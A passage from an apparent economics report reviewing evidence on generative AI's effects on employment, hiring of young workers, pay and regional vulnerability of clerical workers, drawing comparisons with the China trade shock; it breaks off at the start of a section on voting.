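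Office work is also spread more evenly across the country than furniture making, so we may learn less from comparing regions. If AI eliminated a fifth of clerical jobs everywhere, a town where clerical work makes up 11% of jobs would lose 2.2% of its jobs, and a town where it makes up 10% would lose 2.0%. A study like those of Chinese imports would have to estimate AI's effect from that difference of 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary changes in local economies could easily hide. An AI shock could therefore cause larger national losses than Chinese imports did and still produce weaker regional evidence.

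The even spread of job losses has an advantage because a town losing 2% of its jobs is less likely than a furniture town to lose its suppliers, tax revenue and young people all at once. It also leaves displaced clerks with less to gain by moving, but this might matter less in practice than in theory because Americans in zones exposed to import competition rarely moved even when other regions were growing.

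Factory workers were also unusually likely to work in high-paying industries. In 2000, 83% of manufacturing workers without a degree were in industries that paid above average for workers of the same ability, compared with 37% of such workers in other sectors. Many who lost a factory job lost that premium permanently. Office workers whose employers pay no such premium have less to lose from changing industries.

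The China shock built up over nearly two decades. Arnaud Costinot and co-authors have studied a much faster trade shock in Finland, whose exports to the Soviet Union collapsed around 1991. This happened during a severe national recession, so displaced Finns had to look for work when few employers were hiring. Displaced clerks might find similarly few openings in office work if employers cut jobs quickly.

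Trade and AI also differ in where the production gains occur. Chinese factories took over some of the output that American factories had made, and China bought little in return. In 2007, the United States bought $330 billion of goods from China and sold it $57 billion. If an American insurer automates its billing, the savings go to its owners, customers or remaining staff, much as some Japanese firms grew by using cheap Chinese parts. But cheap inputs have not always created jobs. Studies of the United States found no clear employment gain in industries that bought from sectors competing with China. The savings may not stay in the town where the billing clerks worked, either. If they go to shareholders in other states, local shops lose the clerks' spending and gain no new customers.

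## What payroll, register and survey data show about AI so far

Employers that have adopted AI seem mostly to have left jobs unfilled, and the clearest signs of this so far are among people in their early twenties. Plant closures, Chinese imports and dial telephones, by contrast, ended jobs that people already held.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, three Stanford economists reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations had held steady.

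Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published a revised version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, in August 2026, with data to June. They estimate that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones, up from 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. They find no comparable gap for experienced workers and see no widespread displacement.

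The 19% is a relative effect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. If each group had begun with 1,000 young workers, the exposed group would have ended with 890, which is 19% fewer than the other group's 1,100.

The same 19% gap in the payroll comparison can reflect different effects of AI, depending on why the less exposed group grew. If both groups would have grown by 10% without AI, AI has removed 210 jobs for young people. If the less exposed group grew because young people who couldn't get exposed jobs took less exposed ones, most of the 110 missing from the exposed group are among the 100 extra in the less exposed group. The true loss in exposed jobs is then 11%, and young people's total employment has hardly changed.

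Most of the adjustment came from hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Employment fell where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and it was flat or rising where AI mostly helps them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young people fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. Much clerical work follows written procedures, so software can do most of what a beginner in billing can.

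A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, shows that employment fell among the youngest customer service representatives but stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones. The figures come from firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so they leave out employers that closed or started up in that time.

### What else could explain the gap

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots arrived, and may have hurt AI-exposed industries most. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were bound to hire less afterwards. Remote work may have made employers less willing to take on beginners, and AI-exposed jobs are often ones that people can do from home.

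Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, control for exposure to interest rates and for remote work, or measure AI exposure in other ways. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. As for over-hiring, exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it.

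Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the economists account for it, so part of the gap could reflect a weak market for new graduates in general. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in the education, health care and public administration sectors.

In the revision, which uses improved data, the estimates from comparing workers within the same firm still point the same way, but they depend more on how the economists set up the calculation. This is another weakness, because comparing workers within a firm removes anything that hit the whole firm and so is the best protection against mistaking an employer's troubles for an effect of AI.

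In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Morgan Frank and colleagues dispute the timing of the decline. If exposed occupations were already losing ground, researchers who start their comparison in November 2022 attribute to AI a decline that had other causes. Frank and colleagues also used millions of university syllabi to identify what graduates had studied. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with what language models can do had shorter job searches, and they earned more in their first job if they entered a highly exposed occupation. These findings are evidence against the idea that AI has made such skills worthless. But employers who hire fewer beginners may be taking only the strongest, whose pay is a poor guide to the prospects of the people they turned away.

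Government records partly support both sides. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Tucker that found hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment some of these trends may have begun earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that some of the divergence in their data began before generative AI was widely used.

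It is well established that young Americans have lost ground in exposed occupations, mostly because of reduced hiring. It is still unclear how much of this AI caused. The education result and the earlier trends both suggest that AI caused less than the full 19%, but interest rates and the pandemic can't easily explain a gap that is still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

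The American payroll study doesn't record which employers use AI, so it infers AI's influence from people's occupations. In Denmark, the national statistics office asks firms about AI use every year, and a register records every wage payment in the country each month. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, combined the survey and the register at Denmark's central bank. They followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compared them with firms in the same narrowly defined industry that reported none.

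Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to employ more educated people, so comparing their employment directly with that of other firms would mislead. The economists instead extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its later employment differed from that trend. For example, a firm with 50 employees that had been growing by 4% a year would reach about 56 after three years. If it still had 50, it would be 11% below its trend, although it hadn't shrunk.

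| Employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Shortfall against trend |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | 6% |
| All adopters, by late 2025 | 11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff, by late 2025 | about 15% |
| Larger adopters | none measurable |
| Adopters' staff in AI-exposed occupations | 25% |
| Adopters' staff in other occupations | 7% |

Employers that adopted AI hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. Their number of staff with under two years in the job fell about 24% below trend, and their workforce grew older. The shortfall was larger among young people with university degrees, much as in the United States. Larger adopters kept their total headcount on trend while shifting it from exposed occupations to others, perhaps because they have more departments to move work into.

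Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim, because a firm may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to stay lean. Their method also extends each firm's trend from 2021 and 2022, when many firms were growing fast after the pandemic. If future adopters had over-hired more than the comparison firms, they would have fallen below that trend even without AI. The match between the two groups before 2023 does little to rule this out, because the economists fitted the trends to those same years.

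The size of the estimate also depends on the method, so it is less certain than the direction. In slides presented in June 2026, titled *Prompting Change*, the same team estimated a gap of about 8% after two years. The estimate rose to about 14% when they gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters.

Other European evidence seems to disagree. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To isolate the effect of AI, they predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms. Adoption raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. Part of the difference may come from the annual accounts that most such studies use. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their Danish calculation with annual accounts, the margin of error ran from about −8% to +5%, so such data could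 easily miss a shortfall of 6%.

### Why Danish totals barely moved

The shortfall at firms that adopted AI has not shown up in Denmark's total employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, took this to suggest that the people those firms would have hired found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). The June slides contain the same interpretation, that AI spread slowly enough, compared with ordinary turnover, for other employers to hire them. Firms that never adopted AI grew.

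This is the benign outcome of a shock to one part of a worker pool, and it depends on there being enough other employers. The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. If the newer adopters also cut their hiring, more people will be applying to fewer firms. The economists could follow only the 2023 adopters for long, so nobody yet knows whether later ones will behave the same way.

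Danish industries with many exposed jobs lost employment, but only about a quarter of the decline comes from firms that adopted AI doing worse than others in their industry. The rest comes from industries where firms were shrinking across the board. A study that only compared exposed industries with others could therefore attribute about four times as much of the decline to AI adoption. Some of the remaining three-quarters might still be due to AI, for instance if adopters took customers from their competitors, but it could equally come from a slump in those industries.

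Bonin and colleagues also found that adopters' wages did not change, but this isn't good evidence that AI hasn't affected pay. If adopters stop hiring bookkeepers, every employer in the area can offer bookkeepers less, including firms that have never used AI. Pay then falls equally at adopters and non-adopters, so the estimated effect is zero. According to the June slides, the wage result is partly due to the study's design.

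### Pay and job moves in exposed occupations

Economists have to compare occupations to see losses that spread to all employers of an occupation. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) does this for American industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. It uses the government's wage survey up to 2025, and job adverts and online career profiles up to June 2026. It compares an occupation near the bottom of the exposure ranking (the 10th percentile) with one near the top (the 90th), before and after ChatGPT's release.

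| Outcome | Change in highly exposed occupations, relative to little exposed ones |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, all workers | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in job adverts | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new jobs | −10.8% |
| Total employment | no detectable change |
| Moves to another job within 90 days | −2.8 per 100 workers a year |
| Departures with no new job within 90 days | no detectable change |

All pay figures are adjusted for inflation, so they can fall without anyone's salary being cut. Pay fell more in new jobs, as one would expect if employers find it easier to offer newcomers less than to cut existing salaries. The fall was about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, and there was no significant change in senior positions. Junior workers over 40 also lost out, so AI may be holding back people well outside the age group in the payroll study.

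The job-move figures are the closest anyone has come to observing spillovers through outside options. Before ChatGPT, about 10% of these workers moved straight to another job each year, and the estimated drop is more than a quarter of that rate. Azar and colleagues also measured how strongly departures respond to pay. On average, an employer whose posted pay is 10% below the rest can expect about 23% more departures. After ChatGPT, this response weakened for highly exposed workers and barely changed for others. A firm can now underpay its billing clerks with less risk of losing them, as expected when workers have fewer other jobs to move to.

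Lower pay with steady employment also resembles Fan's prediction for a clustered shock, in which workers stay put because the related jobs they could move to are losing value too. Easier entry to these occupations, as in Althoff and Reichardt's simulation, could produce the same pattern. But fewer job moves fit weaker outside options better, since easier entry should help people change jobs.

Many of the starting salaries are a commercial provider's estimates, based on job titles, employers and locations. People also have to update their own career profiles, so some recent job moves may be missing, which matters if workers in exposed occupations update theirs later than others do. The comparisons within the same firm and year, and the controls for remote work, still make interest rates and remote work unlikely explanations.

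The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay has hardly adjusted, which seems to conflict with the falls in pay that Azar and colleagues found. But the payroll study excluded bonuses and shares and covered the whole economy, whereas Azar and colleagues found the largest falls in pay for new jobs in office-based industries. These differences may explain the conflict, though nobody has shown that they do.

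### Moving out of declining occupations

Fewer people are changing jobs, but some still change occupation. Song and colleagues followed Americans in highly AI-exposed occupations from 2018 to 2024, using a survey that asks about people's current job and their longest job of the previous year. About 10.1% of workers in declining occupations switched occupation each year, the same share as in stable ones and slightly more than in growing ones (9.5%).

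The headline finding is that, after adjusting for how many jobs each occupation has, people leaving a declining occupation have 5.2 times the odds of entering another declining occupation as of entering a growing one. The actual shares are much closer together. The adjusted ratio is higher because growing occupations are larger on average, so the model predicts that more people will enter them and treats any shortfall as a sign of blocked routes.

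| Destination of people leaving a declining occupation | Share of movers | Odds compared with a stable destination, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Another declining occupation | 38% | 2.44 |
| A stable occupation | 34% | 1 |
| A growing occupation | 28% | 0.47 |

Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives 5.2, whereas dividing 38% by 28% gives only about 1.4. One of the paper's notes describes 0.47 as a comparison with people who start in stable occupations, but the appendix coefficients show that it compares destinations for people who start in declining ones. The same calculation for people leaving stable occupations gives about 3.5. Declining occupations therefore do tilt people towards other declining occupations, but only about one and a half times as much as stable occupations do, a far weaker effect than 5.2 suggests.

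The finding that 70% of moves brought no improvement applies to people who went from one declining occupation to another. It counts a move as upward only if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5% higher, so the 70% includes sideways moves and small gains. The figure is a prediction for white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high-school education, and it is based on typical pay in each occupation, not what the movers earned. Among similar people who moved from a declining occupation to a growing one, 57% did not move up. Workers who left a declining occupation moved up more often (about 41%) than those who left a stable one (34%), probably because declining occupations pay less to begin with.

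Much of the study period predates ChatGPT, so the study describes the range of job moves open to office workers before AI could have changed it much. That range was already narrower than average. The figures on destinations also cover only people who found work in a new occupation.

Freelance platforms show AI's effects sooner than most workplaces, because clients there can stop buying overnight. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies of them. Demand for writing and translation fell sharply, especially for short jobs, and even highly rated illustrators lost work and income once image generators appeared. One study found 17% fewer adverts for image work, and competition among freelancers increased, much as theory predicts when a pool of workers becomes crowded. Some left the platform, while some programmers avoided the crowding by using ChatGPT to take on kinds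 of programming they hadn't done before. Demand for skilled freelancers rose in work that AI helps with, such as machine learning, but demand for novices fell. Freelancers have no notice periods or colleagues to cover for, so these losses came much faster than they would in an office, and platform records don't show whether those who left found other work.

### People who say AI took their job

Surveys suggest that few people have lost a job to AI, though their estimates differ. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3% had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026. Twice as many had taken a role that AI created, and 9% had received a promotion linked to it. The poll covered only people in work, so it misses anyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another.

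*Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which just 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. The two figures can't both describe the same thing, because if 3% of all workers had lost a job to AI and those losses were only 1% of layoffs, there would have been three layoffs for every worker in the country. Question wording probably explains much of the difference, since restructuring was a common answer in the Gallup survey and a firm may restructure because of AI.

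A national survey of 1,000 Americans who had lost a job in the previous five years found that those who blamed AI were more likely to have found new work, and found it faster, than those who lost their jobs for other reasons. But those who blamed AI were more often computer specialists, city dwellers and people who knew AI well, all of whom would probably have found work sooner anyway. Some workers may also not realize that AI contributed to their job loss, such as a clerk whose employer stopped replacing staff after buying new software and later closed her department.

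### What cuts in hiring conceal

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, gives the largest estimate of missing jobs. It reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place".

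More than half of the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers name interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the fall in white-collar industries began long before AI's recent advances threatened wider job losses. A more specific sign is that the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

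National statistics can't settle the question either. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026) examines employment growth in 686 American occupations from 2022 to 2025. More exposed occupations grew slightly less, but the margin of error included both a gap three times as large and a small advantage for the more exposed occupations. The lack of a significant effect in such data therefore doesn't rule out a real one.

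Payroll records and surveys of displaced workers also show little about the people affected by cuts in hiring. A graduate who applies for forty billing jobs and ends up working in a restaurant counts as employed in payroll records and is missing from the surveys, which start with people who lost a job. Danish registers cover the whole population, and so far the employment rate and pay of young Danes have not clearly diverged from those of other age groups. No equivalent American evidence exists yet.

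No one can yet measure lasting earnings losses from AI. Some studies of earlier job losses followed people for up to twenty years, but someone who lost an office job at the start of 2024 has less than three years of records so far. The people to watch are probably displaced clerks whose employers never used AI. They lose their jobs for ordinary reasons, such as a merger, and then look for work among employers that have stopped hiring beginners and may be hiring fewer clerks altogether. In the career profiles that Azar and colleagues used, long spells without work had not become more common among exposed workers by mid-2026, but such profiles are a poor record of unemployment.

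Layoffs may follow reduced hiring, because turnover can absorb only gradual cuts. Before ChatGPT, about 16% of workers in these industries left their employer each year. In highly exposed occupations, that rate has since fallen by about three points relative to the least exposed. An employer that stops hiring can therefore shrink a department of highly exposed workers by about 13% a year without dismissing anyone, instead of 16%. As workers' alternatives get worse, fewer leave, and an employer that wants to cut quickly has to turn to layoffs sooner.

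## Where AI-exposed jobs and the most vulnerable workers are

Data on AI-related job losses by region barely exist, so most regional maps show where exposed occupations are. Researchers take a national exposure score for each occupation and average it over the jobs in a place:

exposure(c) = Σ [L(i, c) / L(c)] × s(i)

L(i, c) is the number of workers in occupation i in place c, L(c) is the total number of workers in place c, and s(i) is occupation i's score. Autor and colleagues measured exposure to Chinese imports in much the same way, using industries instead of occupations.

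*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a job-risk index by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, measures a place's exposure by averaging occupation scores across its workers. For example, Abilene, Texas, has 50 chief executives, whose occupation scores 0.63, so they contribute 50 × 0.63 = 31.5. The contributions of all occupations total 31,890.5, and dividing by Abilene's 63,940 workers gives an exposure of 0.50.

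Estimated AI exposure is highest in big, well-educated cities, whereas earlier automation hit smaller and less educated places hardest. In Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, 43% of workers in San Jose could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, used data on what people do with Anthropic's Claude instead of ratings of what AI could do. They gave twice as much weight to uses that automate a task as to uses that assist a person. San Jose's county, San Francisco and Manhattan again had high scores, and Nevada had the lowest score of any state.

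AI exposure varies modestly between places. Brookings estimates that it averages 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. By contrast, exposure to Chinese imports was nearly twice as high in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th.

### What exposure maps leave out

An exposure map gives a bookkeeper in San Francisco and one in rural Wyoming the same score, although their employers may adopt AI years apart. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) shows that occupational exposure strongly predicts who uses generative AI in European workplaces. But the link weakens after adjusting for skills, industry and type of workplace, so people with the same score use AI at different rates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the scores also describe work as firms organise it today. A firm that adopts AI may redesign the work and eliminate some of the scored tasks.

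Remote workers may live far from the employer who decides whether to automate their jobs. In 2024, about 56% of Americans in business and financial occupations and 25% in office and administrative support did some paid work from home, according to BLS figures in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026). A clerk in Ohio may lose her job because an employer in Seattle decides to automate it, and a remote vacancy in Ohio may attract applicants from every state. Still, a local map of exposed jobs is accurate for most people, since about 73% of American workers live and work in the same county.

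The maps also don't account for demand. Cheaper accounting may bring enough new business to preserve jobs at a firm with customers across the country, but probably not at one that serves a single town. The scores also leave out effects that cross regional borders. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists commuting, migration and supply chains among the links that can spread a shock from one region to its neighbours and so bias comparisons between regions.

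### Who could cope with losing a job

Two workers equally exposed to AI can face very different losses. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) combines four measures into an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could get through a job loss. The index covers 356 occupations, which include 95.9% of American workers.

| Part of the index | Measure for each occupation | Correlation with AI exposure |
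|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth apart from homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | 0.59 |
| Local job density | Workers of all kinds per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are | 0.43 |
| Skill transferability | Average similarity to all other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | 0.23 |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | 0.15 |

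Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked the occupations by the result. A score of 75 means the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have a greater capacity to adapt to losing their jobs, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, such as software development and financial analysis. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for capacity, and 86% of them are women.

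The correlations in the table suggest why exposed workers look adaptable. They tend to have savings and work in dense cities, but their skills transfer only slightly better than other people's. Savings let displaced workers search for longer without hardship, but do much less to raise their later pay. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance worth two months' earnings lengthened the search without meaningfully raising wages. So a high adaptability score doesn't rule out the lasting earnings losses found in studies of displaced workers.

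The 6.1 million turn out to be in only ten occupations. The seven largest are:

| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2,500,000 | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,700,000 | 59% | 14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24 |
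| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 157,000 | 50% | 15 |
| Interviewers for government benefits | 156,000 | 59% | 18 |

General office clerks and secretaries make up more than two-thirds of the group, so its size depends heavily on where the cutoff falls. Receptionists score 30, just above the cutoff of 25. Raising the cutoff to 30 would add about 1.3 million people, while 2.5 million would drop out if general office clerks scored four points higher. The group excludes data entry keyers, bookkeeping clerks and customer service representatives, although BLS expects all three occupations to shrink.

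Another version of the study, summarised by the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers 300 occupations and puts only 3.3 million workers in the vulnerable group. Manning and Aguirre report in both versions that these workers are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, a much firmer finding than either total.

### College towns and state capitals

Manning and Aguirre calculated the vulnerable group's share of employment in 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The share averages 3.9% and ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%. In nine out of ten areas, it is between 3.1% and 5.2%.

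The highest shares of vulnerable workers are in college towns such as Laramie in Wyoming, Huntsville in Texas and Stillwater in Oklahoma, in state capitals such as Springfield in Illinois, Carson City in Nevada and Frankfort in Kentucky, and in small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state agencies employ many secretaries and clerks in the college towns and capitals. The shares in San Jose (2.9%), Seattle (3.1%) and San Francisco (3.4%) are below average, though the largest cities have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers.

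The map probably understates the difference between small towns and big cities. Each occupation has a single national score, which reflects local job density only as a national average, so a secretary in Laramie gets the same adaptability score as one in Manhattan. The map in effect shows where people in the ten occupations work. If Laramie's university cut its office staff, a secretary there would have far fewer other employers to try than one laid off in Manhattan.

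Public employers, however, may be slower to cut jobs. A 2025 review that Manning and Aguirre cited found that 84% to 97% of programmers were using AI, compared with 22% of people in public service roles. Those figures are probably out of date, but if the gap remains, some of the most vulnerable towns have more time to prepare than their scores suggest.

### If the neighbouring occupations shrink too

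Manning and colleagues warn that the index "may be most informative when displacement is relatively isolated", because the evidence behind it comes from local job losses. A closer look at the index's formulas suggests how badly it would do in a clustered shock. Skill transferability for occupation i is

T(i) = Σ L(j) × (1 + g(j)) × sim(i, j) / Σ L(j) × (1 + g(j))

where L(j) is the number of jobs in occupation j, g(j) is its projected growth over ten years, and sim(i, j) is the similarity of the two occupations' skills.

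Suppose a payroll clerk's job has a similarity of 0.95 to other office jobs and an average similarity of 0.70 to all other jobs. Office and administrative work makes up about 12% of jobs, so her score, weighted by share of jobs, is 0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.70 = 0.73. The score falls only to 0.72 if AI eliminates half of all office jobs, and to 0.70 if it eliminates all of them.

The formula hardly reacts because it measures how similar the average remaining job is, not how many similar jobs remain. A small drop in the score could still change an occupation's rank if scores are close together. But the clerk has lost half of her most suitable openings and faces more competition for the rest. Dividing the number of openings in closely related occupations by the number of people looking for them would capture both changes.

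Local job density has a similar weakness because it counts workers of every kind. Losing half its office jobs would lower a typical city's density by about 6%. If every city lost the same share, no occupation's rank would change, because the index only compares occupations with one another. The evidence for including density also comes largely from plant closures and other job losses in particular places. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers in denser areas were less likely to have to change occupation, presumably because other employers nearby needed the same work. A clustered shock removes much of that advantage.

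The next job on a worker's career path is often exposed to AI too. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) studies Americans without a four-year degree. It uses "Gateway" occupations to mean jobs that people typically use to move up from low-paid work, and "Destination" occupations to mean the better-paid jobs these lead to. Only 51% of the paths between the two are not highly exposed to AI. Customer service, for example, can lead to payroll work, which is one of the ten vulnerable occupations.

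Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network linking occupations that share work activities. Management, office support, and business and finance had the highest average exposure and were at the centre of the network. Workers in central occupations can normally move to many other jobs, but here many of those jobs are also exposed.

The 26.5 million figure is therefore too reassuring for a clustered shock. These workers' savings would still help them, though a longer job search would use up more of that money. Transferable skills and dense job markets would help less. These workers' adaptability could also hurt others. A displaced financial analyst who takes a job as an office manager recovers some of her pay, but she fills a post that a secretary might have been promoted into. Manning and Aguirre mention a related risk, that displaced clerks could crowd into child care,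 which AI barely affects.

### Forecasts that depend on a threshold

Some researchers go beyond exposure and forecast when particular cities will be at risk. Gupta and Kumar scored 236 occupations in five metropolitan areas by how much of the work AI agents could complete without handing it back to a person. They then multiplied each score by the share of this potential that employers in the area would be using:

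V = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where L is the highest level adoption reaches, k is the speed of adoption and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. Gupta and Kumar classify an occupation as moderate risk if its score is at least 0.35.

| Share of occupations at or above 0.35 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 70.8% | 93.2% |
| Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0% | 60.2% |
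| New York | 0% | 2.5% |

In the main forecast, the occupation scores are the same everywhere and only the adoption curve varies. San Francisco is ahead because Gupta and Kumar assumed that it adopts AI faster. The threshold then exaggerates the gap. Credit analysts, who have one of the highest scores, reach 0.43 in San Francisco in 2027. In the forecast, Seattle's adoption that year is about 79% of San Francisco's, so credit analysts there reach only about 0.34 and fall below the threshold.

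Gupta and Kumar chose the 0.35 cutoff to match levels of task displacement in earlier research. Nobody has observed that jobs start to disappear at that level. The result also depends heavily on the assumed speed of adoption. The share of San Francisco occupations that cross the cutoff by 2027 is 2.5% with a slower adoption curve and 87.3% with a faster one. San Francisco stays ahead in every scenario, but all the scenarios assume that it started earlier and adopts faster.

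Gupta and Kumar also tested their scores against actual employment. Across 296 combinations of occupation and region, the correlation between the score and job growth from 2023 to 2024 was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. They predicted a correlation more negative than −0.15 for the following year. Industries differed more clearly: in the second quarter of 2025, employment was 0.6% lower than a year earlier in finance, law and business support, and 3.6% higher in healthcare. This is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because healthcare was growing for other reasons, such as an ageing population.

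Digital Planet's broader forecast is that AI could eliminate 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. San Jose has the highest expected loss among major metropolitan areas, and Boulder, Ann Arbor and other university towns also rank high. The forecast leaves out any jobs that AI creates.

The calculation starts with data on how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It assumes that the most automated tasks are already 25% automated and moves every task five steps along an S-shaped curve. A task that is 1% automated today reaches 60%, and one at 10% reaches 94%. With three steps instead of five, the 1% task would reach only 17%. Digital Planet's method doesn't fix how many years a step takes, so the period of two to five years is a judgement.

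### Whether large cities are safer

San Jose has the highest expected job losses on Digital Planet's list and one of the lowest shares of vulnerable workers on Manning and Aguirre's. The rankings are compatible because the first estimates job losses and the second measures the share of workers who would struggle to replace a lost job. Neither shows whether an office worker is better off in a large city.

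A large city has a clear advantage when one employer cuts jobs or one occupation shrinks, because other firms nearby still need similar work. It would probably keep some of this advantage if several related occupations shrank together, since employers rarely all adopt a technology at once. In a city with 500 large offices, some will still be hiring clerks while others automate, whereas in a town where the university employs most of the clerks, one decision can eliminate most of the openings.

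Large cities may be especially vulnerable because they employ many analysts, administrators, programmers and clerks. If AI reduces demand for all of them, the people who normally have the most options will compete for the same remaining office jobs, and shops and restaurants will lose business as these workers spend less. Small towns have fewer alternative jobs, but fewer displaced professionals would compete for them. Moving to another city, which protected many younger Germans after mass layoffs, would help less if office jobs were shrinking there too.

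Which effect is stronger probably depends on how fast firms adopt AI. If adoption takes a decade, the variety of employers in a large city should outweigh the crowding. If most firms cut office jobs within two or three years, the number of employers would matter much less than the number of suitable jobs outside the exposed occupations. None of the maps shows that number. Researchers could estimate it by counting the openings in each area that need similar skills, pay about as much and have low AI exposure, then compare that count with the number of exposed workers nearby.

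## How past job losses changed votes, and what people say about AI

Voting also changed in the parts of the United States and Britain that lost the most work to Chinese imports. Economists and political scientists have measured that change with the same kinds of comparison they used for jobs and pay. Most of this evidence concerns factory workers. The evidence on AI so far consists only of opinion polls and one American election, the November 2026 midterms, which came before any large wave of office layoffs.

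### Blaming the president for lost jobs

In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) used eight years of records from individual American plants to compare job losses from foreign competition with changes in the president's share of the local vote. Voters punished the president substantially more for these losses than for others, especially when the employer had moved the work abroad.

The effect was modest nationally, but in Wisconsin it was larger than the swing needed to change the state's result, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain research. Even a small effect could exceed that swing, because Wisconsin's margin was under half a percentage point in both 2000 and 2004.

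How voters react to a job loss depends partly on its cause, which could matter a great deal for AI. People in a town know why the jobs went when a factory moves abroad, but an insurer can cut billing jobs by not replacing clerks who leave, with no layoffs for the local paper to report. Only 1% of laid-off Americans in the Gallup survey described earlier gave AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff. If voters mostly punish losses whose cause they can see, hiring cuts may lose politicians few votes until layoffs begin.

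### Imports and the Brexit vote

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) measured how much three decades of growth in Chinese imports had affected each region, based on the industries it had historically specialised in. Its measure and instrumental variable are close to those that Autor and colleagues used for American commuting zones.

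Regions more exposed to Chinese competition tended to vote more for Leave. A region one standard deviation more exposed than another gave Leave about two percentage points more support, which is not trivial given that Leave won by 3.8 points. But this estimate compares regions with each other, and it doesn't show how the country as a whole would have voted without Chinese competition.

### Which American party gained

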